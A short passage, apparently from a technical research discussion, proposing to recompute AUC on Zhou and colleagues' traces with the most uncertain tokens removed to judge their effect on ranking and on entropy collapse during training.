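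Researchers could recompute the AUC on Zhou and colleagues' traces with the most uncertain tokens removed, which requires no training. If the AUC barely changes, those tokens matter little to the ranking before training, and any benefit from not rewarding low entropy at them would have to appear later, as a slower collapse.
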